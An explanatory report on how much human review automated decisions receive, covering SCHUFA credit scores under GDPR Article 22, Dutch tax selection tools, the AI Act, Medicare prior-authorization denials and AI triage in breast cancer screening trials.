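The judgment puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information, but that company cannot grant the loan. An applicant with a false entry may have to persuade an employee at SCHUFA to correct it, then go back to the bank, where another employee can approve the application. By then, someone else may have bought the flat she wanted. OQ waited more than five years between her complaint and the court's ruling.

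In a second case, in February 2025, the court clarified what a company must tell the person affected. According to the legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the company must explain which of her data it used and how, in a way she can understand. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be enough of an explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator can examine the material privately and decide how much she may see.

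### When a score is decisive

Under this test, whether SCHUFA's score counts as a decision depends on what a bank later does with it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. But some of SCHUFA's duties to inform people apply before it processes their data, when it cannot know how its customers will use the score.

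A high refusal rate does not prove that the score decided the outcome either. Suppose 200 people with low scores apply to a bank and its staff refuse 190 of them. The score may have led to these refusals, or the staff may have refused for another reason, such as low income. The bank could find out by having staff assess the same files with the scores hidden. If they still refused 180, the score would account for only about ten refusals, whereas if they refused 80, it would account for about 110. A rejected applicant cannot run this experiment, so much depends on whether the applicant or the bank must prove what role the score played.

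German courts have disagreed about this, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. The last row of the table adds the October 2026 rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

| Court | What makes the score a decision |
|---|---|
| Leipzig Regional Court, 2024 | An abstract risk that lenders will treat it as decisive |
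| Bayreuth Regional Court, 2025 | A presumption that it is decisive, which SCHUFA can rebut |
| Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich, 2025 | Concrete evidence that it determined a particular decision |
| Federal Court of Justice, 2026 | A presumption, if a refusal closely follows the score |

The Bayreuth court thought it highly unusual for a mass-market lender to approve someone after a negative SCHUFA result. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations, and SCHUFA announced that it would appeal. The higher courts replied that the Court of Justice had not created a general presumption. They also relied on German laws that require lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets. But a duty to consider income does not show that a lender did so, and PayTechLaw notes that lawyers still dispute how much weight lenders must give these factors for very small loans.

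The Federal Court of Justice ruled on four cases on 21 October 2026. Schebitz (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that SCHUFA had already given the claimants their stored data, the scores it had sent out over the past year, and tables of the types of data used and the associated default risk. The claimants also wanted to know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. The court sent all four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, so SCHUFA does not have to disclose anything more for now.

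Hubrig (2026), in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), calls the new presumption a "lightning and thunder rule". If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows immediately, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal, so the applicant no longer needs the bank's internal records to prove it. This presumably helps most with online loans, where the answer comes within minutes, and less with a landlord who takes three weeks to reply.

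Hubrig objects that only people whom a score has already harmed can get the fuller explanation. Someone who wants to know how SCHUFA weighs her data before she applies for a mortgage has no right to find out. That is the wrong order for correcting mistakes, because an error found before she applies does her no harm, but she may lose the house if it is found afterwards. The argument for the court's approach is that Article 22 concerns decisions, and no decision has been made until a lender uses the score.

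### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has made some of this information available anyway. In March 2026 it introduced a score with 12 published criteria, replacing a method that used about 250 data points. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, describes how it works. Scores run from 0 to 999, and people can add up their own points. Someone with no recorded payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has settled an old debt gets 100 at first and 152 after two years. SCHUFA does not calculate a score while a payment problem is unresolved.

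People can now see their data and score in a free SCHUFA account, which lets them dispute a wrong entry before a lender acts on it. But SCHUFA updates the account only at the start of each quarter, so an entry made in mid-January may not appear until April. Lenders can also keep using the old scores until the end of 2028, and by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that bought SCHUFA's industry scores had switched to the new one. A person may therefore see a good score in their account while their bank uses a different one.

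A new rule on scoring in Germany's data protection act took effect on 20 November 2026. When it was still a proposal, PayTechLaw wrote that it was meant to give score calculation its own legal basis under Article 22. If courts accept it, a decisive score will no longer be unlawful merely because software produced it, and disputes will probably shift to whether the safeguards are good enough.

Lenders have a reason to keep a score from being decisive. PayTechLaw warns them against using it as a knock-out criterion and advises them to document what else they considered. Credit agencies protect themselves with contracts that forbid their customers to rely solely or decisively on the score. Such a clause helps an applicant only if it changes how the bank's staff work.

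### Dutch tax returns: a person between the decision and its consequences

The Dutch tax office uses software to decide which income tax returns its employees should check. Every return goes through a set of selection rules. Many of these rules are based on general assumptions, for example that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. If no rule applies, the software issues the tax assessment automatically. If one does, the return may go to an employee.

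In 2024 the government asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whether this required new legislation. The authority answered in October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It interpreted the law and had not investigated how the tax office worked in practice.

The authority reads "decision" as broadly as the Court of Justice did. It counts any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, so selecting a tax return for checking and passing over it are both decisions. Article 22 applies only if the consequences are legal or significant. The authority therefore places human intervention after the automated decision and before its consequences. In the benefits office, the program would make its decision when it lists a claimant on 4 May, and an officer would have to assess the case before the payment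 stops on 28 May. The UK test of meaningful human involvement leads to much the same deadline.

How soon a person must step in therefore depends on what the selection sets in motion.

| What follows automatically from selection | Does it affect the taxpayer significantly? |
|---|---|
| Questions to answer, or a later assessment | Normally not |
| A higher chance that someone finds an error | Not by itself |
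| A full check of the return or the business accounts | Normally not, but a full check of the return may if it recurs every year |
| An unannounced home visit | Probably |
| A risk flag that the office stores for other uses or shares | Readily |

A stored flag matters because the employee who checks the return may have no control over it. Suppose software flags a self-employed plumber's return, and an employee reads it and finds nothing wrong. His tax assessment is correct. But if the flag stays on file, it may cause another check next year, and if another agency has received a copy, that agency may treat him as a risk too. The employee reviewed the return before the assessment took effect, but the flag had already taken effect by then. The authority considers such automatic storage or sharing unlawful unless a specific law allows it and provides safeguards.

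For returns that the software does not flag, the tax office can issue the assessment without human involvement. The authority reasons that the assessment follows from the return and other known facts, so the risk profile has not changed the amount. A taxpayer who forgot a deduction would still pay too much. The authority says that systems should also look for signs of mistakes that hurt the taxpayer, which would catch some of the cases that a search for underpaid tax misses.

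Dutch administrative law normally requires officials to hear people before certain adverse decisions, but it makes an exception for financial decisions if an appeal can completely undo the harm. The authority also concludes that the software must recognise cases where an appeal could not do this. For example, someone on a low income who owes a large sum within weeks may have to sell the car she drives to work, and a refund the following spring will not get it back. The system should take such a case out of the automatic process and let her respond before the decision is made.

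### How the Dutch advice fits with SCHUFA

A member of the Dutch parliament asked whether the authority was being more lenient than the Court of Justice. The government denied this in a March 2025 letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). It said that both start from the same rules, and that under the SCHUFA judgment a decision can count as automated even if a person formally takes it. A human step is therefore not enough unless the person can judge whether the selection was right in that case, which requires knowing how the software works and how it influences the result.

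The two positions are consistent if employees actually check the selected tax returns. A low SCHUFA score nearly always led to the loan being refused, whereas a selected return should lead to a correction only if the employee finds an error. If employees simply corrected every selected return as the software suggested, the selection would determine the tax bill much as the score determined whether the applicant got the loan.

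The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt has criticised the advice. It sets five conditions for using risk selection without a specific law:

- The agency has investigated and addressed the risk of discrimination.
- It checks regularly for discrimination that occurs anyway.
- Consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection has no other significant automatic effects.
- People can find out that it happened.

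Çapkurt finds these conditions hard to derive from Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. Two ministers partly agreed in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers. They explained that the conditions apply to selection outside the prohibition, and acknowledged that nobody has definitively settled what makes human intervention meaningful.

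In the same answers, dated 1 July 2025, the ministers said that, as far as they knew, agencies let consequences follow only after such intervention. The tax office had already given the authority a less reassuring account in April. In August the authority wrote in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) that the office had more than 100 selection tools, and that for some of them there was no human intervention or the office did not know whether there was any. For more than half, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. The office may still have complied with the law, since a selection without significant consequences needs no human intervention. But where it does not know whether a person intervenes, it cannot show that someone does so in time. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde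 selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that the authority could not establish whether the office complied with Article 22 and wanted a plan by 1 December 2025.

The authority had published general guidance on human intervention in July. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists appropriate timing among the requirements. It also lists reviewers who consider factors the algorithm leaves out, and screens that do not encourage automation bias. Given the 2024 advice, appropriate timing has to mean at least that a person can intervene before any significant consequence. For the plumber, that would be before the flag leaves the tax office, which may be months before anyone opens his return.

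### The view that the stage of review does not matter

*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* argues instead that a human decision breaks the automated chain if the reviewer has real discretion and uses it, and that the stage at which this happens is "irrelevant". A loan officer who reads the whole application and reaches her own conclusion has therefore made the decision, even if she is the last to see the application, after it has been scored.

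This is convincing for the loan officer because nothing has happened to the applicant before she reads the file, and she can still approve the loan. It is less convincing for the plumber's stored flag, or for a job applicant whose file never reaches the manager. The UK regulator recognises that a candidate whom the software leaves off the list may never get a human decision. The commentary nevertheless classifies automated pre-selection of job applications as generally not significant, on the ground that it only prepares a later human decision.

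In other respects the commentary is strict. It does not count random spot checks, or merely deciding not to intervene, as human involvement. A suspension therefore becomes a human decision if an officer examines the case and approves it, but not if the officer just lets a veto window close. To discourage rubber-stamping, the commentary suggests requiring staff to give reasons when they follow the software's proposal. Michigan's consultants had recommended nearly the opposite, that examiners who disagreed with the software should need extra approval.

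### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 22 restricts certain decisions, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
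- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These powers cover most of what a reviewer needs at a checkpoint, but the article does not generally specify when the reviewer must use them. A bank could give its staff a working override but have them review refusals only a week after the letters go out.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to simple identity checks, such as unlocking a phone, and EU or national law can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum work where two reviewers would be disproportionate.

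Suppose a system produces 100 matches, 90 of them wrong, and each reviewer fails to notice a wrong match one time in ten. The number of wrong matches that get through is

*one reviewer: 90 × 0.1 = 9*

*two independent reviewers: 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9*

The word "separately" matters because the number stays at nine if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees. Adding a second check also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, one reviewer will confirm nine out of ten, and two will jointly confirm about eight.

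Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws. The list does not include choosing which tax returns to check. SCHUFA's new points table may also be too simple to count as AI under the Act. Article 22 has applied since 2018, even to software that follows a single if-then rule.

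## Health insurance in the United States: appeals after a denial of care

American health insurance relies heavily on appeals after a decision, while European data protection law puts great weight on whether a person took part in the decision before it took effect. In 2024, private insurers in Medicare reversed about four in five of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed, but almost nine in ten denials were never appealed.

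Under prior authorization, an insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that it did not approve in advance. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. By 2024, 33 million of its members had chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, found that 99% of these members need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has seldom required it.

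### Waiting for an operation, or leaving a nursing home

Suppose a Medicare Advantage member needs spinal surgery. Her surgeon sends the plan a request, and software compares it with the plan's criteria. If the request matches, the plan may approve it within seconds. If not, it goes to the plan's staff, and federal rules require a doctor or another qualified professional to review the case before the plan denies it on medical grounds. The plan has seven days to answer, or 72 hours if the request is urgent. Before January 2026, the limit for standard requests was 14 days.

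After a denial, she or her surgeon can appeal to the plan, which normally has 30 days to decide. If it still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer outside the company, who has another 30 days. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the reviews can take

*7 + 30 + 30 = 67 days*

plus the time the surgeon needs to write the appeal. Urgent appeals are much faster. But until someone approves the operation, she goes without it unless she can pay for it herself. Families in HMRC's second rollout kept their Child Benefit while they answered questions. In prior authorization the default is no treatment, so every extra review lengthens the patient's wait, even one that ends in her favour.

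A nursing-home stay is different because the care has already begun. If the woman is recovering in a nursing home and the plan decides that she no longer needs to be there, it must warn her at least two days before coverage ends. She can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, but if she loses, she has to leave or pay. At a hypothetical $400 a day, three more weeks would cost $8,400. Welfare recipients, by comparison, have a constitutional right to a hearing before their payments stop.

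If she pays the $8,400 to stay and wins a further appeal, the plan can refund her. If she goes home because she doesn't have the money, she can't get back the three weeks of physiotherapy she missed, even if she later wins. A late appeal is therefore much more useful to someone with savings.

### How many denials reach an appeal

KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage in 2024 are the latest available. The numbers of appeals and reversals below follow from its percentages.

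| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Insurers thus reversed about 9% of all their denials. Another 3.6 million denials were never appealed, so the staff who heard appeals had no chance to reverse them. Some of these patients presumably accepted another treatment, and others may have been too ill to appeal or may not have known that they could. The share who appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health.

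Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth and Elevance each issued about 13 denials per 100 members, but UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. The rates differed because Elevance handled 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth handled 1.0. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine care that it nearly always approves.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

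Appealed denials probably aren't typical of all denials, because a surgeon is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal that she expects to win. It therefore doesn't follow that about 81% of all denials were wrong.

Here are two invented insurers that each deny 1,000 requests. Their appeal reviewers never make a mistake.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 93 | 93 |
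| Correct denials that patients appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |

Both insurers would report the same appeal figures, although B makes four times as many mistakes. At A, patients with a wrong denial are about 17 times as likely to appeal as other denied patients, while at B the two groups are about equally likely to.

If every reversal corrected a mistake, the real figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9% to 98%. The rate is 9% if every other denial was right, and 98% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. To estimate the actual rate, Medicare could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials that patients did not appeal.

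A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a necessary document. In that case, the denial was correct based on the file, but the patient still qualified for the care, and the reviewer could have asked for the document. Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. In traditional Medicare in 2022, reviewers reversed 64% of appealed denials for medical equipment and 22% for certain outpatient hospital services. Medicare Advantage insurers do not yet have to report their figures by service.

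### The lawsuit over nH Predict

nH Predict is a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises their claim. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to deny care, in breach of the patients' insurance agreements.

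UnitedHealth said in 2023 that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and that the tool does not make them. It said the tool helps staff tell families and carers what care a patient may need. But a prediction can affect a decision that a person formally makes. The news site STAT reported that year that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. Even if staff had to meet that target only on average, they would have to offset nearly every extra day they allowed one patient by shortening another patient's stay.

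In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) responds to viral posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". The complaint based that figure on denials that were reversed on appeal, but it also stated that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the AI's accuracy in cases that were not appealed.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue. The contract claims depend on plan documents that promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in the trade publication Becker's. The patients therefore may not have to show that the predictions were inaccurate if they can show that the program effectively made the decisions.

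The judge refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named plaintiffs. Law360 reported that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. By September the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the allegations were true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) gave the parties until April 2027 to question each other's trial experts, and the court has since postponed other deadlines.

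### Doctors who sign denials in batches

A doctor may sign a denial after almost no review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 50,000 hours if they had spent ten minutes on each claim.

Cigna's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the diagnoses for which the company would cover the test or procedure. It put the mismatches in batches, which doctors could sign without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine services, does not use AI, and takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The timing is an important difference from prior authorization, which is decided before treatment, but a patient could still receive a bill she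 didn't expect. By Baum and Laux's causal test, the doctors were a gate, since no denial went out without a signature, but they could hardly have noticed a wrong denial in 1.2 seconds.

### Requiring a clinician before the denial

California has required a person at this earlier stage since January 2025. Under the state's Physicians Make Decisions Act, only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Software may still approve requests. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Arizona, Texas and Washington as states that also bar denials by AI alone. These laws generally do not cover Medicare Advantage, which federal rules govern.

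It makes sense to treat approvals and denials differently, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient in pain for weeks. Automatic approvals also shorten the wait, a potential benefit that Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, alongside their concerns about improper denials.

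Insurers should be able to afford a proper review of each denial. Spending ten minutes on each of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials would take about 680,000 hours, or the work of some 380 full-time clinicians. The real number would be higher, because clinicians would also read requests they then approved. But Medicare Advantage already requires a qualified professional to review medical denials, and insurers still reverse most of those that patients appeal. Requiring a qualified reviewer evidently doesn't ensure that the reviewer has the full file or enough time to read it.

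### The WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, expanded prior authorization in traditional Medicare. Its six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 groups of services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired private companies to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

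Figures from Texas suggest that this review matters. According to Healthcare Dive, the companies' first assessment approved only 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. The figures, from a lawsuit that cites the Washington Post, cover only the first months. Out of every 100 requests, the reviewers would have approved 22 of the 38 that did not pass at first. If all 38 had been denied, and patients had appealed as often and as successfully as in Medicare Advantage, they would have appealed about four of the denials and won three or four.

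The clinician's review does not shorten the wait. The companies are supposed to answer within three days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care* that CMS wrote to the New Jersey contractor in February about 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued for the programme's records, found one request unanswered for 83 days. The New Jersey contractor took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. CMS's letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care.

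*Snapshot Report*, from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, argues against the pilot and describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington State who needed an injection for severe back pain. The contractor denied the injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March after his doctor appealed. The approval came more than seven weeks after the first request. His case counts as a success in the appeal statistics, even though he could not drive or leave the house while he waited and cancelled an anniversary cruise.

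About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Patients still faced long waits. The records that EFF obtained include complaints from March, in which medical providers said that the contractor's slow responses had left patients in pain. CMS could instead set a general rule that any request still unanswered after three days counts as approved. Treatment could then go ahead unless the contractor refused it within three days, so a backlog would not keep patients waiting longer than that. But Medicare would risk paying for some useless or fraudulent treatment whenever requests surged.

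### How the contractors earn their money

CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending they prevent. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes the contractors have a reason to decide correctly the first time, because it monitors denials and can cut a contractor's payments or remove the contractor from the pilot. A contractor also earns nothing on a denial that a patient overturns on appeal.

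Taking back a contractor's payment when a denial is overturned on appeal is a weak safeguard if few people appeal. In traditional Medicare in 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a contractor would lose its payment on fewer than 2% of its denials. EFF says that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%. These figures don't prove that any contractor has denied care to make money, but checking a random sample of denials would give contractors a much stronger reason to be careful than appeals do.

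### The case for asking first

Insurers and the government have good reasons to review some care in advance. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can earn more by ordering treatment that does the patient little good. Needless treatment can also harm patients, since any operation has risks, and the USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorization could help them avoid it. KFF reports that when Medicare began requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, it saved about $650 million over four years, and the results were good enough that Medicare expanded the program nationwide.

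Insurers also say that most patients hardly notice the process. A CVS Health spokesman told The Epoch Times that the company approves more than 95% of eligible requests within 24 hours, California Insider reports. But doctors have to prepare the approved requests too, and Medicare Advantage insurers approve about 12 requests for every one they deny.

Under WISeR, a provider can instead treat the patient without prior authorization and face a review later, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025). This avoids delaying treatment, but the provider may not get paid. A hospital that cannot afford that risk will ask first, so for many patients this option may not be available in practice.

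### First results

WISeR quickly reduced the use of the services it covers. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared health records from the six states with those from the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Relative to the trend elsewhere, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and the other services by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall.

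In the raw numbers from Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, injections fell by 7% in the pilot states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so about two-thirds of the gap is growth that did not happen in the pilot states.

The pilot's effect on injections also shrank from about 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three. Doctors may have learned how to write successful requests, or patients whose injections were delayed in February may have had them in May. If so, the pilot partly delayed care that Medicare later paid for.

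Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors may never have requested some of it, because a doctor who expects a long delay can suggest something else. The contractor's clinician then never reviews the case, and the patient has no denial to appeal. If the injection would have done no good, the pilot has worked as CMS intended. But if the patient needed it, the only sign may be that she later takes more painkillers or has surgery. Researchers could look for this by following patients in the pilot states and elsewhere.

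## Breast cancer screening: software that decides how many doctors look

Researchers can count many breast screening mistakes that nobody appealed, by following women who got a normal result and seeing who develops cancer. In a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, radiologists who worked with AI did 44% fewer readings, and no more cancers came to light after screening than under the usual system.

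### Double reading and two ways to reduce it

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so more than 99% of the images show no cancer. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

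Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, and software can reduce the work by triage, either by varying the number of readers or by clearing some images automatically.

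| | Low-risk images | High-risk images | If the software underrates a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | No software is involved |
| Triage by number of readers | One radiologist | Two radiologists | One person can still notice it |
| Automatic clearing | Nobody | Two radiologists | The woman gets a normal result |

By default, a woman gets a normal result and waits for her next invitation, which comes after 18 months to two years in Sweden and three years in the UK. A missed cancer can grow during that time. No one can say exactly when it becomes too late to correct the mistake, because some tumours spread within months and others hardly change.

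### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested the use of AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading after staff had taken their X-rays. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

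In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations got each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and any examination the program failed to process went to standard reading.

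This should take about 1.1 readings per woman (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2). The actual figure, including consensus meetings, was 1.15, compared with 2.07 in the other group. The screening results below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two rows show the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026). The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

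| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that are diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so they are a good measure of what a programme misses.

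Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the lighter workload. They found 12% fewer, though allowing for chance, the true effect could lie between 35% fewer and 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out a 20% increase, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), although the researchers report these differences only as descriptions.

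Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The computer assigned women at random, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Some of the other 65 cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Chance may also explain some of the gap. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and about half of those were high-grade, the kind that doctors worry about most.

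This affects how to read the rise in sensitivity, which is the share of known cancers that screening found:

*AI-supported: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%*

*standard: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%*

Every extra cancer found raises this figure, whether or not finding it helped the woman.

MASAI took away the second reader for most images, but it also gave the remaining reader a risk score and, for some images, marks. It therefore does not show that one radiologist working without software is as good as two. The benefit may not carry over to the United States, where a study led by Emily Ambinder of Johns Hopkins found that an AI tool made no significant difference to cancer detection or recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *AI mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*.

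### Automatic clearing in Córdoba

The best recent study of automatic clearing comes from Córdoba in Spain and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the researchers used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 31,301 women who came for routine screening between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, low-risk examinations counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's support.

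ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the program, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination in the study went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Radiologists therefore still looked at the images that the program had cleared, and no woman had to rely on the program alone. This design was neither a simulation on past images nor a full live trial.

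The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each extra cancer found, about six more women without cancer were recalled. In MASAI, only seven more women without cancer were recalled for 76 extra cancers. The increases in Córdoba came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, the detection and recall rates stayed about the same.

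The extra cancers must have been found in the images that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing an image cannot find a cancer. A programme could use that support without clearing any images. The total can also rise even if clearing causes some cancers to be missed. If AI support helps radiologists find 40 more cancers, but clearing misses ten that would have been found before, the programme reports 30 more cancers, and those ten women are worse off.

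### How many cancers a threshold loses

Researchers can estimate these losses separately by running software on old images whose outcomes they know. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, using a different program, Vara, on about a million Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers in these examinations. The right-hand column below is calculated from the study's counts.

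| Share of examinations cleared | Cancers found by radiologists that the program would have cleared | Further examinations cleared for each further cancer lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | about 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | about 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.4%) | about 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | about 460 |

When the program clears the first half of the examinations, it misses very few cancers. Raising the share it clears from 80% to 90% misses about 50 times as many for the same saving in work. A manager who looks only at the average may overlook this increase, because even at 90% the program clears an average of more than 2,000 examinations for every cancer it misses.

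Of the 107 cancers lost at the 70% threshold, 12 had looked suspicious enough for both radiologists to rate them at least 3 on a five-point scale.

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) adds a possible gain to this calculation. Radiologists might notice cancers they would otherwise overlook if they had fewer images to read and a larger share of them were suspicious. The study simulated this on 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre.

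At the looser of two thresholds, the program cleared 75% of the mammograms, including 141 with cancers that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed only 66 cancers among the mammograms it kept, so even finding all of those would not have made up for the loss. At the stricter threshold, the program cleared 36% and missed 30 cancers that radiologists had caught, while the mammograms it kept included 129 cancers that radiologists had missed. Radiologists would have to find 23% of those 129 to offset that loss. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration, but nobody knows what share radiologists would actually find.

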